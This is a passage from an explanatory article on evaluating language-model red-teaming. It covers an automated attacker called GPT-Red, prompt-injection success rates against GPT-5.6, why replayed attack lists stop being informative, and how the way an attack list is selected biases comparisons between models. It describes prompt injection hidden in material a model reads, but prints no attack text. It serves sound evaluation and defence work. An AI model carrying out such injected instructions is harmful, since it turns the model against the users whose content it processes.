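Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find kinds of attack that it would not. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that it is weak at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation and not yet very good at using images. A developer who replaced all human testers with GPT-Red could therefore get a lower success rate on those attacks and mistake it for an improvement.

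### Why attack lists age

Testers can keep the attacker constant by replaying a fixed list of attacks against every new version of a model. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed lists are useful for comparison, but argues that red teaming should also discover new failures. The two aims conflict because developers learn from old attacks, and once a model has learned to resist those on a list, a low success rate no longer shows how it would handle others.

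Attack success rates against GPT-5.6 differed between replayed and newly written attacks. Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks that people had written for the contest, and none succeeded, apart from one that the judge had misclassified. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the contest's scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded (about 3.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*).

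OpenAI says it kept the human attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. An attack list can therefore lose value even if nobody trains on it, because training on similar attacks may be enough. The contest also ran most models, including GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 at a high reasoning level. The result on the old list may reflect both better training and more reasoning.

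Other published tests of GPT-5.6 against prompt injection give a wide range of results.

| Attacks | Success rate against GPT-5.6 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | 0% | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the contest's scenarios | just under 4% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% | MIT Technology Review |

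In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model as a user, whereas in the contest the attack was hidden in material the model read. Each rate may be correct for its own set of attacks. A competitor's rate of 2% would look worse than the rate in the second row and better than the one in the third, but neither comparison would mean much unless the competitor's model had been tested with the same attacks.

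Using the same automated attacker each time doesn't make reports fully comparable, because the attacker can become outdated. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each OpenAI release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. But OpenAI trained those models against GPT-Red or its predecessors, so the trend is better evidence of resistance to GPT-Red than to an attacker that uses different methods.

### Running the old and new lists side by side

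The contest's organisers plan to hold regular rounds with new scenarios and current models. This keeps the attacks up to date, but a change in the success rate between rounds could come from either the models or the scenarios. Running both sets of scenarios on both versions of the system separates the two effects. The following results are invented.

| | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 20% | 30% |
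| Version 2 | 5% | 15% |

A report that used only the current list each time would show a fall from 20% to 15%, which understates the improvement. On the old list, the rate fell by three quarters, from 20% to 5%, and on the new list it fell by half, from 30% to 15%. If the developer had seen the old list but not the new one, the new list gives the better estimate of the improvement.

The table also shows why a tester can't convert old results with a fixed factor. The success rate on the new list is 1.5 times that on the old list for version 1, but three times for version 2. Only a rerun of version 1 could reveal this. UK Government BEIS recommends such reruns when a test changes, but acknowledges that they can be expensive, especially for agents. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, a rerun is impossible, and the tester should start a new series instead of joining the two lines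 on a chart.

A new list of attacks can also favour one version because of how the testers compiled it. The contest's organisers collected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against 15 models, although four models that can't process images were tested on only 2,449. The success rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. But 344 of the attacks were on the list because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were there for working on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest.

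The published figures show that the selection of attacks can explain only part of the gap between the two models. If all 344 attacks worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 37% of the other 2,335 would still have succeeded against it. At most 18% of those 2,335 could have succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, even if none of the 344 did.
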